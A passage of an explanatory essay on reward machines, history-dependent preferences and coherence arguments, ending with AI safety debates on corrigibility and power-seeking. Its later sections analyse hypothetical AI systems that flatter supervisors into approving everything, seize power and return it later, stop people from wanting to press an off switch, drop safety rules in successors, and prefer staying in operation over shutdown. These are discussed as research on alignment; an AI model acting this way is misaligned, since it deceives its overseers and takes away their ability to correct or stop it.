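An agent that knows the machine can learn more from each step, because it can calculate what the step would have earned in every other machine state. Suppose the robot wanders from the hall into the office without coffee. It earns 0, but with coffee it would have earned 1. If all estimates start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the estimate for going to the office with coffee rises to 0.5 before the robot has found the kitchen. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these *counterfactual experiences* still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every combined state.

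The method assumes that the machine state affects only the rewards. If carrying coffee made the robot more likely to slip, data from walks without coffee would be misleading about walks with it.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also describe a method that splits the task at the machine's transitions and learns a separate policy for each part. It can learn quickly, but it may settle on the wrong behavior because each policy is trained only to finish its own part as soon as possible. Suppose one coffee station is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the office. The robot goes to the nearer station and takes 13 steps instead of 9.

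### Tasks that need more than finite memory

A reward machine can sort histories into only a finite number of kinds. It can count up to any limit the designer fixes in advance. For example, four machine states are enough to reward an agent for completing its third lap. But no reward machine can reward an agent for visiting one room exactly as often as another in a run of unlimited length, because the difference between the two counts can grow without bound.

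*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a *stack* to a reward machine. A stack is a pile of symbols that the machine can change only at the top. In the paper's example, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by the same route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way out, it checks that the agent reverses the move on top, then removes that move from the stack. The machine can also use a stack to compare two counts, by adding a symbol for each visit to one room and removing one for each visit to another.

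The extra memory can make learning much harder. Up to ten moves in four directions can produce 1,398,101 different stacks, so a policy that depends on the whole stack may need a table of actions that many times larger. But the agent needs only the top symbol to find its way back. If the policy uses only that symbol from the stack, the table is at most 5 times larger, and Varricchione and colleagues note that such a policy can still be optimal in the maze.

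Earlier researchers gave reward machines counters instead of a stack. With two or more counters, such a machine can in principle recognize any pattern that a computer can. But for some tasks, the number of combinations of counter values grows exponentially with the length of the history.

Even finite machines can become unwieldy. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) note that translating temporal logic into a reward machine typically produces a large automaton that obscures the original task. They instead run several machines in parallel and take a weighted sum of their rewards. This makes the task easier to read, but the agent still has to keep track of every machine's state, and three machines with four states each allow up to 64 combinations.

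### Noisy rewards

If nobody has specified the reward machine, the agent can try to infer it from the rewards it receives, but noise in those rewards makes this harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes an agent that has to collect equipment, mine gold or platinum, and carry it to a market where prices fluctuate. If the same sequence of events earns 0.95 on one trip and 1.08 on another, no ordinary reward machine fits both trips. When the sequences differ slightly, an algorithm may keep adding machine states to explain differences in reward that are due to chance.

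A *stochastic reward machine* gives each transition a probability distribution over rewards. Corazza and colleagues prove that two such machines have the same optimal policy if their expected rewards match for every sequence of events, so their algorithm only has to get these averages right. It also needs a known limit on the noise and assumes that the noise doesn't completely hide the difference between two rewards with different averages.

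### Does the reward depend on history, or does the world?

An agent that sees only part of the state may mistake a fact about the world for a feature of its rewards. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that must pick up a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. The agent sees only which area it is in, and gets a reward for sitting on the sofa if it has been to the toilet.

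A reward machine with two states, one for before the agent has been to the toilet and one for after, predicts every reward correctly. But it doesn't record whether the agent has the key, so the agent can't tell whether the locked door will open. Wu and colleagues therefore add a *transition machine*, which tracks the past events that affect what the agent will observe next. In Haskell's terms, the reward machine stores the memory that belongs to taste, and the transition machine stores the memory that belongs to belief.

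In a variation, the agent gets its reward for entering the locked room. The goal is only to be in the room, so it is a goal about states. The reward seems to depend on history because trying the door earns 1 if the agent has picked up the key and 0 if it hasn't.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of this confusion in a randomly generated 25-by-25 grid. They first inferred the transition machine from 10,000 recorded runs and added its state to the agent's observations. The reward machine they then inferred had 2 states, compared with 15 without this step. With 1,000 runs, the numbers were 2 and 218. A Q-learning agent that used both machines converged to the optimal policy. The method is so far limited to deterministic environments, but the problem is general. Someone who infers an agent's goals from its rewards alone may mistake an effect of the environment, such as a locked door, for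 a complicated preference about the past.

Most of this research assumes that someone has told the agent which events to look for. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) trained a neural network to learn the events and the reward machine together from map positions or images. Over five runs per task, their agents generally earned more reward in training than agents with an ordinary recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The lead was clearest on tasks with items to avoid. However, they gave their model the correct number of event types, which a designer often wouldn't know.

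### Agents with and without a record of the past

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward machines from plain-English task descriptions. They used the same model, which can also process images, to detect events in pictures of the environment. In 114 of 120 attempts, the model wrote a machine equivalent to an expert's. They trained the agents with the experts' machines, on 12 tasks in three simulated environments with five runs each.

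In one task, the agent had to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. Agents with a reward machine succeeded every time, while three methods without one succeeded 14 to 31 percent of the time. The other agents had some memory through their recurrent networks, and they learned from different signals, such as a model's judgment of whether the whole task was complete, so the gap doesn't measure the value of memory alone.

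Another of their tests better isolates the effect of memory. A model looked at shuffled images of an agent visiting a triangle and then a circle, and estimated the agent's progress in each image. The correlation between its estimates and the true order was 0.54. When visited objects turned yellow, the correlation rose to 0.88, because each image now showed which objects the agent had already visited.

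A reward machine depends on accurate event detection. When agents had to close and lock a drawer and a window, they succeeded 53 percent of the time with the model's event labels and 97 percent of the time with perfect labels.

Agents can also learn what to remember without a reward machine. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compares five networks with memory to one without. The agent had to follow an invisible path. A wrong step sent it back to the start but left the path unchanged, so it could succeed by remembering where it had gone wrong.

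Over ten runs each, the networks with memory succeeded 14 to 20 percent of the time, and the one without memory succeeded 6 percent of the time. A bonus for seeing unfamiliar things raised the best network with memory to 63 percent but lowered the one without memory to almost zero. Memory helped little until the agent explored enough to find something worth remembering. The memory stored where the path was, so it is part of the agent's beliefs.

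### Adding the return so far

Some goals depend on how much reward an agent has collected in total, regardless of the order of events. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues handle such goals with *stock augmentation*, which includes the return so far in the state. It also helps a risk-averse gambler whose choices depend on past winnings.

Suppose an agent needs 10 coins after two rounds to pay a debt. In each round, it can take 4 coins or gamble on an even chance of winning 10. The gamble yields 5 coins on average, so an agent that maximizes its expected winnings gambles twice. But the best first choice for paying the debt depends on how many coins the agent already has. If it starts with 2, taking 4 coins both times guarantees that it can pay, while gambling twice gives it only a 75 percent chance. If it starts with none, its best plan is to gamble until it wins, which gives it a 75 percent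 chance.

To pursue such a goal with a Markov reward, let $W_t$ be the total so far and $f$ the value of the final total. In the example, $f$ is 1 for 10 or more coins and 0 otherwise. The reward for each step is

$$f(W_{t+1}) - f(W_t).$$

Without further discounting, these rewards telescope as in potential-based shaping, so maximizing their expected sum maximizes the expected value of $f$. Each reward depends only on the old and new states, because both include the total. If the original rewards are discounted, the state must also include the step number, which determines how much the next reward adds to the total.

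If the agent can have anywhere from 0 to 100 coins, stock augmentation multiplies the number of states by 101. With no upper limit, the number of states is infinite, and no finite reward machine could store the total. But the total doesn't normally show the order of events, so the coffee robot couldn't use it to determine whether it went to the kitchen before the office.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

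Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms. By their definition, one formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself. The table shows six of the 17.

| Formalism | What the agent maximizes | An objective it can't express |
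|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | expected return | the "one or the other but not both" ranking behind the pill robot's task |
| reward machines | expected return, with rewards from the machine | one whose value jumps after a tiny change in the policy |
| linear temporal logic | the probability that a formula is true of the history | a strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
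| long-run average reward | average reward per step over an endless run | a preference about the early steps only |
| function of the return | the expected value of $f(G)$ | at least a 50 percent chance of some history, with no benefit from a higher chance |
| function of the policy | any number assigned to each policy | some rankings that put one goal strictly before another |

The formalism in the fifth row includes the goals that stock augmentation serves, and it is as expressive as an arbitrary utility function over histories. The proof chooses rewards that give every history a different return, so the return identifies the history. For example, if the twitching robot gets a reward of 1 for each twitch and 0 for each rest, with a discount factor of 0.1, then twitching at seconds 2, 3, 7 and 10 has a return of 0.110001001, and the digits show when it twitched. If $f$ is 1 for that number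 and 0 for all others, the goal is the one from Shah's construction. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on allowing $f$ to be any function, however irregular.

Other formalisms are expressive only if the designer specifies a great deal. A function of several expected returns can capture any objective that depends only on the probabilities of histories, but it may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000 rewards.

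The comparison covers only policies that are memoryless in the original environment. For the coffee robot, this includes the policy that tosses a coin in the hall but excludes the one that uses the reward machine's state to deliver the coffee directly. The results are therefore less informative about reward machines as engineers use them, though Subramani and colleagues report that many of their findings also hold for policies with memory.

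They didn't measure how hard it is to learn with each formalism, but the jumps in the table's second row suggest one difficulty. Suppose a robot must never step on a decoration, over an endless run. Whether its probability of doing so is 0.1 or 0.001 per step, it will almost certainly break one eventually. Both policies have zero probability of satisfying the formula, so the objective doesn't reward the robot for becoming a hundred times more careful. A reward machine that subtracts 1 for the first broken decoration, with a discount factor of 0.99, does reward the improvement, because the expected penalty falls from about 0.92 to 0.09. But discounting also makes a distant accident count for almost nothing, which would be unacceptable to someone who wants the decorations to last forever.

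## If the state can always be enlarged, does the restriction say anything?

Adding one bit to the state makes the coffee robot's reward Markov, and the mathematics doesn't limit how much more a designer can add. If the state records everything that has happened, any utility function over histories is also a utility function over final states. Final-state utility then rules out no more than history-based utility does, which is almost nothing.

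### The objection in full

Let the enlarged state at each step be the history so far, $\tilde s_t = h_t$. For any utility function $U$ over complete histories, define a utility function over the final enlarged states:

$$\tilde u(\tilde s_T) = U(h_T).$$

The two functions give every history the same value, so the same policies are optimal for both.

For the agent in the three rooms, adding a record of the rooms visited to the state turns 9 final states into 27, one for each history. Staying put now ends at (A, 10, "A, A, A") and the paid tour ends at (A, 7, "B, C, A"). The proof that the tour is a mistake compared two states that differed only in coins. The new states also differ in the record, so an agent that likes coins can still prefer the one at the end of the tour. Adding a ten-bit record of its twitches to the state is enough to make the twitching robot a maximizer of final-state utility.

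The theorem about final states remains true in the enlarged model, but it has nothing to apply to, because no two paths meet.

So a preference is Markov, or about states, only relative to a given state description. For example, the wish to take exactly one pill a day becomes Markov once the state records whether the morning's pill was taken. Adding detail to the state never makes a Markov reward non-Markovian, because the reward can ignore it, but removing detail can. Enlarging the state therefore never adds to the behavior that the restriction excludes, and may reduce it.

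### A log that affects nothing

The easiest way to enlarge a state is to add an *action log*, a list of everything the agent has chosen to do. A modeler can add one to any model because the log affects nothing else in it. Adding one can still change what the model implies about typical goals.

Suppose a robot either switches itself off or stays on, and then has two chances to set a lamp to red or green. Staying on allows four possible color sequences, while switching off allows only one, in which the lamp stays dark. The model still lists a red or green choice at each step after shutdown, but these choices have no effect. If we draw a utility for each of the five sequences at random from the same continuous range, the probability that the best one requires staying on is 4/5. If we add a log of every choice, including those without effect, there are four possible logs if the robot stays on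 and four if it doesn't, so the probability falls to 1/2.

No real recorder could produce that log. A camera in the room would film a robot that was switched off, and the film would be the same whatever choices the robot had in the model. If a camera replaces the log, the probability is still 4/5.

Adding a small log to a large world need not change what most agents want. The probability falls to 1/2 only if goals are as likely to depend on the log as on anything else. If we draw utilities over the lamp's colors alone, the probability returns to 4/5. The log changes which goals a modeler can express, but it isn't evidence about which goals an agent is likely to have.

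### Reversible physics

If physics is reversible, as in the objection that Ngo set aside, the exact state of the universe already determines its past, so nobody needs to add a log. For example, a woman's wish never to move her little finger is in principle equivalent to an enormously complicated preference about the positions and speeds of air molecules on January 1, 2050.

This works only if the state is very complete. Suppose one molecule's spin matches its neighbor's at the start, and each tap of her finger reverses that molecule's spin. If the spins still match in 2050, she has either never tapped or tapped an even number of times. Reversibility guarantees that some other trace distinguishes these cases, perhaps in her muscles or her brain, provided the state includes the woman herself and everything she has affected.

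Nobody could read a trace of the past in the world's exact microstate. Any description of the world that people can use leaves most of it out, so many paths lead to the same described state. The theorem about final states also doesn't apply to the exact microstate if the agent can't see it.

Records that people can read are different, because someone may be able to alter them. If the woman cares only about what a ledger of her finger movements shows in 2050, she can move her finger for twenty years and then alter the ledger. Her goal is about a state, and she can satisfy it through conduct that would violate her original wish. If nobody could ever alter the ledger, the same conduct would satisfy both goals. It would then seem more natural to call the ledger a device for carrying out a preference about history.

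### Text that contains its own past

A language model's context, the text it works from, is a real record that the model reads at every step, so we can't dismiss it as the modeler's invention or as too detailed to observe.

Suppose a chatbot recommends tea over coffee after one opening and coffee over tea after another. If the state is the text so far, these choices don't conflict, for the same reason that the choices of the program that typed three letters didn't. If an evaluator thinks the openings shouldn't matter and groups the texts by the drink recommended, the choices do conflict. The restriction rules out this behavior only because of how the evaluator grouped the texts.

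Paths can also merge without an evaluator's help. If the system drops old text when a conversation gets too long, two different conversations can leave the model with identical input, and it must then give each possible response the same probability in both. This limits what the model's choices can depend on, but it doesn't determine which complete conversations are equally good.

### The polite guest

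Philosophers and economists have the same dispute about how to describe outcomes. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people's preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. Sen distinguishes *culmination outcomes*, which are how things end up, from *comprehensive outcomes*, which include the act of choice. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads her to the most comfortable chair, but unwilling to take it on her own initiative. The culmination outcome is the same in both cases, since she ends up in the same chair.

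In an earlier example of Sen's, a guest chooses a piece of fruit and the host gets the piece she leaves. She takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But when offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one. These choices form a cycle if the outcomes are just pieces of fruit. The cycle disappears if the big apple, the orange and the small apple are worth 3, 2 and 1 to her, and we subtract 3 when she takes the big apple and leaves the host the small one. The big apple is then worth 3 when the alternative is the orange, but 0 when the alternative is the small apple.

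This redescription has some content, because it predicts that she will take the big apple if the host doesn't want any fruit.

Sen's other reason for attending to the act of choice is that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. The visitor who picks room A from one door and room B from another may never have settled how the rooms compare. If so, adding a variable to the state would misdescribe her, and so would assigning the rooms equal utilities.

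### Maurice's holidays

Maurice, a traveller in an example by the philosopher John Broome, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. Given a choice between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. The numbers from the fruit example also fit his preferences. Home is worth 3, Rome 2 and the mountains 1, and he loses 3 if he turns down the mountains to stay at home.

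Broome worries that this move is always available. Johanna Thoma writes, in a chapter also called *Decision Theory*, that any preference cycle disappears if an option counts as a different outcome whenever the alternative changes. She adds that if outcomes are so detailed that none occurs twice, nobody's choices can reveal a cycle.

Broome suggests counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could describe outcomes as finely as we like, but hold that rationality requires indifference between outcomes that don't differ in this way. On either rule, Maurice escapes the cycle if avoiding cowardice is a good reason, but not if his only reason is that going to the mountains was an option.

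Both rules require a judgment about which preferences are reasonable. Followers of David Hume, who hold that reason can't criticize a desire taken by itself, have to reject both rules. They can answer that decision theory has always started from a description of everything the agent cares about, and that this description has to come from outside the theory. That is a fair account of the theory, but an observer still needs some way to find out what Maurice cares about.

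A new choice can sometimes distinguish between redescriptions that fit the old choices equally well. Suppose Maurice's sister makes the same three choices for another reason. Rome is worth 3 to her, the mountains 2 and home 1, but she feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, which reduces its value to 0. If we offer each of them all three options at once, Maurice goes to Rome and his sister goes to the mountains. An observer whose prediction fails can always invent another outcome, such as "Rome when all three are available," but would then have little reason to trust the next prediction.

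Fine descriptions also create a problem for the theorems that derive utilities from preferences, because completeness then requires comparisons that nobody could face. In Thoma's example, which uses Broome's term *impractical preferences*, the agent must compare an orange with an apple whose alternative is a banana. Nobody could face that choice, because if the orange is available, the alternative to the apple isn't a banana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in Savage's theory, which requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to circumstances. If one outcome is "drinking lemonade in hot weather," the agent must have preferences about an act that produces it when the weather is cold. So redescription can preserve an axiom only by making the theory depend more on choices that no experiment could offer.

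Franz Dietrich and Christian List try to make the choice of description explicit. According to the encyclopedia, they represent preferences as depending on properties of the options, of the options' relation to the context, and of the context itself. For the guest, these might be an apple's size, its being the bigger of the two, and the presence of a host. A theorist can then state which properties may count as reasons.

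### Duties as rankings of outcomes

Some moral philosophers, including James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, have tried to represent duties as rankings of outcomes, a project called *consequentializing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that every outcome of a lie can include the fact that the agent lied, and that an agent's own lies can count differently from other people's.

Suppose Ann can prevent two lies by other people by telling one herself. If every lie lowers utility by 1, she should lie. If her own lie lowers it by 5 and other people's by 1 each, she should refuse, since refusing means a loss of 2 rather than 5. This ranking reproduces her duty not to lie by including her conduct in the outcome. She still has a preference about her own conduct, so we can't infer that she would lie to prevent more lies just because she ranks outcomes.

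Absolute prohibitions are harder to represent. If avoiding the death of an innocent person comes before everything else, Ann may not drive anywhere if staying at home is even slightly safer for others. Treating a death as very bad, but only finitely so, avoids this, but then the prohibition is no longer absolute. For example, if a death is a million times as bad as a journey is good, she may drive when the risk is below one in a million.

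Acts that go beyond duty raise a different problem. If donating a kidney is morally best and people must always do what ranks highest, donation is compulsory. Portmore therefore separates an act's moral ranking from the sacrifice it requires of the agent.

In 2011 the philosopher Campbell Brown argued that some moral theories can't be consequentialized. Some of these theories allow moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. A parent who has promised to be in two places at once may be in such a dilemma. But in any ranking of a finite number of options, at least one has nothing ranked above it, and a consequentialist permits that option. Adding detail to the outcomes can't change this. Redescription is therefore very flexible, but the requirement to choose from the top of a ranking still rules out some theories.

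### Choosing the description first

Final-state utility rules out more if the observer has to choose the state description before seeing the behavior. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell make the point with an analogy from physics. Any electric field could come from some arrangement of charges, but many fields are impossible in a region known to contain no charges. An observer who adds a variable whenever an agent's choices conflict is like a physicist who adds a charge wherever the field doesn't fit.

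Once the description is fixed, any strict preferences that conflict under it count as inconsistent. This assumes the description includes everything the agent cares about. An observer whose description lists only pieces of fruit will wrongly call the polite guest irrational.

Thoma discusses a rule from the philosopher James Joyce for avoiding such mistakes. An outcome needs more detail if the agent would strictly prefer it with some further circumstance added. The rule is sound, but to apply it the observer must already know the agent's preferences. Joyce also allows a coarser description when the agent has good reason to think the full one would lead to the same choice. In an experiment, a practical compromise is to choose the description using half of the trials and test it on the other half.

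### What the agent can observe or control

Another possible rule allows only variables that the agent can observe or influence. "Influence" has to mean reliable control, since people disturb countless molecules whenever they breathe. The rule then excludes the log of choices without effect and the molecular trace of a finger movement.

The restriction to world-states doesn't exclude a language model's context or anything else an agent remembers. If a visitor remembers which door she used, that memory is part of the current state, so the restriction limits agents with good memories much less than agents without them.

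The rule also assumes that the observer knows what the agent can sense and control, which can change. If the agent gets a better instrument, a variable that was off limits may become admissible, and choices that conflicted may stop conflicting even though the agent behaves exactly as before.

### Counting the memory

An observer could instead allow extra memory but count how much an explanation needs. If a house has ten doors that each lead to the same two rooms, A and B, a visitor has 1,024 policies. Without ties, a utility over rooms fits only two of them, always choosing A and always choosing B. If the state also includes a bit that records whether she came in on the north side, the number rises to four.

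But if the observer can decide what the bit records after watching her, one bit is enough to account for any of the 1,024 policies. The bit marks the doors from which she chooses A. So the observer must count the length of the rule that sets the bit, as well as the number of bits in the state. Picking one rule out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, as many as listing her ten choices.

This approach makes nothing strictly impossible, but it gives no credit for consistency to a pattern that needs a special exception for every door. It assumes an agreed language for stating rules, because "north side" is short only in a language that has a term for it. A preference for simple utility functions or natural categories would restrict the description further.

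### One description for many environments

The observer might also require a single utility function, over the same variables, to fit the agent's behavior in many environments. The goal of finishing in the room with the prize, which predicted an agent's walks when the prize moved, could also fit its walks in twenty buildings with different floor plans. A utility function over complete routes needs a separate entry for each building and can't predict the agent's walks in a twenty-first. This requirement excludes descriptions that fit only because of one building's floor plan.

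It doesn't always favor goals about states. The twitching robot repeats the same pattern wherever we put it, so a record of its actions describes its behavior in every environment, and a description of its surroundings adds nothing.

The requirement assumes that "the prize" refers to the same thing in each building and that the agent wants the same things everywhere. For example, a woman who usually plays chess to win may let a child beat her. An observer can describe her as having one goal with more variables or two goals for different settings, and the requirement alone doesn't determine which description is correct.

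### The visitor's extra bit

Adding one bit to the state also removes the inconsistency of the visitor who picks room A from the front door and room B from the side door. If the bit records which door she used, there are four final states instead of two. If A by the front door and B by the side door each have a utility of 1, and the other two states have a utility of 0, each of her choices is strictly best.

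Without the bit, and leaving ties aside, only two of the visitor's four policies are possible, so an observer who sees her pick A at the front door can predict that she will also pick it at the side door. With the bit, all four are possible, and the observer can no longer predict her choice at one door from her choice at the other.

The restriction still makes some predictions, because some paths still lead to the same state. If a footpath and a driveway both lead to the front door, she should pick the same room whichever one she took. She must also be consistent about the doors. Suppose A by the front door is worth 10 to her, B by the side door is worth 7, and each coin is worth 1. She would pay up to 3 coins to enter at the front, so she can't also be willing to pay to enter at the side.

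The bit's other predictions depend on what it records. Suppose each door issues its own ticket, and walking straight ahead leads to A from the front and to B from the side. Her two choices could then reflect a preference for matching the room to the door she used, matching the room to her ticket, or walking straight ahead. Two more trials at the front door would distinguish these preferences.

| What she cares about | Her choice if A and B have changed places | Her choice if she holds a ticket from the side door |
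|---|---|---|
| the door she used | A | A |
| the ticket she holds | A | B |
| walking straight ahead | B | A |

Only the ticket is a fact about the present that somebody could change. If she cares about the ticket, she may be willing to exchange it, but no exchange can change which door she used or how she walked, even if a modeler includes both in the state.

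## Does strong optimization favor goals about future states over rules of conduct?

Mathematically, an agent can care about a ticket it holds, a door it once used or the way it walks. But several AI safety researchers expect very capable AI systems to care mainly about results, either because systems that do are better at hard problems or because they will displace those that don't. Their critics think a system could follow rules about its own conduct and still be almost as capable.

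### Why results might win

Suppose a system has to get a vaccine to a remote town. A rule such as "drive north on the main road" works until a bridge collapses, and no list of rules covers every mishap. A system that chooses each step by whether it helps get the vaccine there can look for a boat instead. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue on such grounds that carrying out long, difficult tasks largely means steering towards results. Soares adds that a system that keeps finding ways past new obstacles behaves as if it wanted the result, whatever its internal workings. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* also describes consequentialism as useful for solving problems.

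This is a good argument that capable systems must plan towards results. But a driver who refuses to steal a boat also plans towards results, so it doesn't follow that a capable system chooses its actions by their results alone.

One reason the route to an outcome might matter less to an agent's choices is that the outcome can last much longer than the route. Suppose an engineer values every year in which a river is clean, and all years count equally. Dredging would foul the river for a year and then give a 95 percent chance that it stays clean. A gentler method keeps it clean this year but gives only a 90 percent chance afterwards. Over $N$ later years, dredging has an expected value of $0.95N$ and the gentler method $1 + 0.9N$, so she should prefer dredging if $N$ is more than 20, even though she cares about the year of the work as much as any other.

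This works only because she adds up the years, and adding them up wouldn't suit a goal like the author's wish for a reader in each of a thousand years.

### Pressure to become consistent

Grace gives another reason to expect goals about results. The twitching robot's behavior fits some utility function, but if its actual preferences conflict with each other, it has a reason to change them. Its makers may also have a reason to change them, and it may lose out to competitors with more consistent preferences. Grace works out only the first of these pressures in detail and expects the other two to be similar.

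In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evenings only, and can't attend the classes that justified the upgrade. An observer could suppose that the program enjoys agreeing to things. But if it really wants the user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs these wishes differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

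Grace expects such an agent to end up with preferences close to its original ones, but more consistent. If it will trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than come to value some elaborate sequence of trades. It will also push harder towards whatever it wants, because it no longer works against itself the way a company does when it replaces its chief executive every few weeks with someone who has different plans.

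These pressures act on conflicts between preferences, and a preference about conduct need not conflict with any other. Grace grants that an agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays has no internal reason to change. Its owner may have a reason to change it if she refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday. But an owner who wants her assistant to be honest has no such reason to remove its honesty. If reform changes agents' values only slightly, an agent that starts out caring about both honesty and money should end up caring about both more consistently.

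Grace also points out that the pressure hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, so it may be weak. She lists Ngo among those who share Shah's view that coherence arguments don't imply goal-directed behavior. The theorems support this view on the choice between states and histories, because none of them specifies the utility function's domain.

### A planner with two scores

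In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes argues that people already combine both kinds of preference and have still invented rocket engines. He sketches an AI system that does the same. It scores every plan separately on how well it fits the ideas "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. He wants the system to be *corrigible*, meaning it lets people switch it off or change its goals, keeps the off switch working, and doesn't manipulate them into pressing it.

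The word "remain" is important. A system that wanted humans to end up in control could take power now and return it much later. So could a system that added up years of human control, for the same reason that the engineer dredged the river. But if the system wants human control to be unbroken, taking power for even a year defeats the goal.

The table gives invented scores for four plans. The average and the product are two possible ways of combining them.

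| Plan | Paperclips | Humans remain in control | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seize every factory | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| run one factory under supervision | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| flatter the supervisors until they approve everything | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Without the last plan, both methods choose the supervised factory. The last plan wins because the system scores flattery at 0.8 for human control. If the right score is 0.1, the plan's average falls to 0.53 and its product to about 0.1. A powerful planner searches through so many plans that it is likely to find some whose effect on human control it misjudges. Byrnes suggests that the system could detect plans for which its concepts break down, and mark those plans down or ask a human. He calls this a hard, open problem.

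A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* objected that the proposal is too vague to assess. Giving control enough weight to make the system safe may make it useless, while giving it less may let the system disempower people through many steps that each look harmless. The commenter wanted a formula and a toy environment, and took MIRI's failure to find a workable formula as evidence that none is easy to find. Byrnes replied that he was rebutting the claim that such research is doomed, which doesn't require a finished design. He added that people can aim at "going to the football game" even though nobody can define it mathematically. This answers the claim of impossibility, but the problem in the table's last row remains serious. By then, Byrnes had become somewhat more skeptical of the approach.

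Another commenter argued that preferences over histories are also the wrong tool for an off switch. Suppose the system's first choice is that nobody presses the switch, its second is that somebody presses it and the system turns off, and its last is that somebody presses it and the system stays on. The system then has a reason to stop people from wanting to press the switch. People want a system that *would* turn off if they chose to press the switch, and a record of what actually happened doesn't settle whether it would. This requirement resembles the modal tasks that Skalse and Abate showed no single Markov reward can express in every environment.

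Byrnes concedes that a system that cares only about paperclips will make more of them, and he regards this as a fact that any safe design has to face. A system that wants people to flourish is also at a disadvantage against one that is free to remove the atmosphere's oxygen to keep its machines from rusting. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes these disadvantages seem easier to accept. It argues, in reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, that people don't need to build systems whose long-term goals would be safe under extreme optimization, especially at intermediate levels of capability.

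### Passing preferences on

A system that can rewrite itself or build a successor might drop its rules of conduct. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), a commenter compares a wish for more human lives with an aversion to personally committing murder. An agent with the wish will build a successor that shares it, because such a successor will save lives. An agent with the aversion might not bother to pass it on, just as someone disgusted by insects may be happy to have somebody else pick them up.

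The same commenter argues that an agent will look for ways to achieve its other goals without breaking its rule, and will see these as clever plans rather than loopholes. The argument seems right for narrow rules that cover only the agent's own actions. It is weaker for a value like integrity, because a person of integrity wouldn't hire someone to lie for her, and if an employer asked her to train an honest successor and she didn't intend to, she would say so.

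Byrnes answers that some preferences about the whole course of events don't mention the agent at all. A system that wants people to stay in control throughout has as much reason to pass its goal on to its successor as one that wants more lives saved. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* he had already noted that a plan to stop being corrigible would score badly for human control, so the system wouldn't choose it. He accepts that the system could still lose the goal by accident.

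### What did Yudkowsky mean?

Byrnes wrote his essay partly to argue against Yudkowsky, whom he read as expecting powerful systems to care only about future states. Several commenters thought this was a misreading. One pointed out that a MIRI paper on corrigibility defines utility over an action, an observation and a second action, which is the whole history in its three-step model. Another took Yudkowsky to mean utility over whole worlds, including how they unfold over time. On that reading, an agent could want diamonds while the stars are burning and paperclips afterwards.

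Both sides can find some support in Yudkowsky's writing. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he allows that someone may consistently value how she feels while making a decision, but doubts that this should matter much when lives are at stake. Byrnes replied that much of Yudkowsky's argument about AI makes sense only if the system cares about later states. Byrnes later added a note to *Foom & Doom 2* saying that he might be misreading Yudkowsky, though he wasn't convinced of it.

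Part of the disagreement is about words. Byrnes counts a preference about both the year 3000 and the year 4000 as a preference about future states, as long as it doesn't depend much on what happens during the agent's plan. The commenter who spoke of whole worlds, however, excluded preferences about the agent's own actions as such. That leaves something close to utility over observation histories, which leaves out rules of conduct.

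### Flipping pixels

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner studied how much an agent's reasons to stay in operation depend on what its utility function is defined over. In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does later affects what it observes. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps control.

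After dying, the agent can have only one observation history. After flipping the second pixel, it has 49 moves left with 10,000 options each, which lead to

$$10{,}000^{49} = 10^{196}$$

different histories. Now take any utility function over observation histories and shuffle its values, so that the same numbers belong to different histories. Turner shows that at least $10^{196}$ out of every $10^{196}+1$ shuffled versions make flipping the second pixel at least as good as dying. If dying happens to be best, swapping its value with that of any of the other $10^{196}$ histories reverses the preference.

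If utility also depends on actions, the advantage disappears, as it did when the lamp robot's state included a log of its choices. Each side now has $10^{196}$ histories, and Turner describes the typical optimal behavior as random twitching.

In the third case, the reward is for states. Turner uses a 2-by-2 pixel grid, lets the agent stay in its last state forever, and has it maximize its average reward per step, so only the last state matters.

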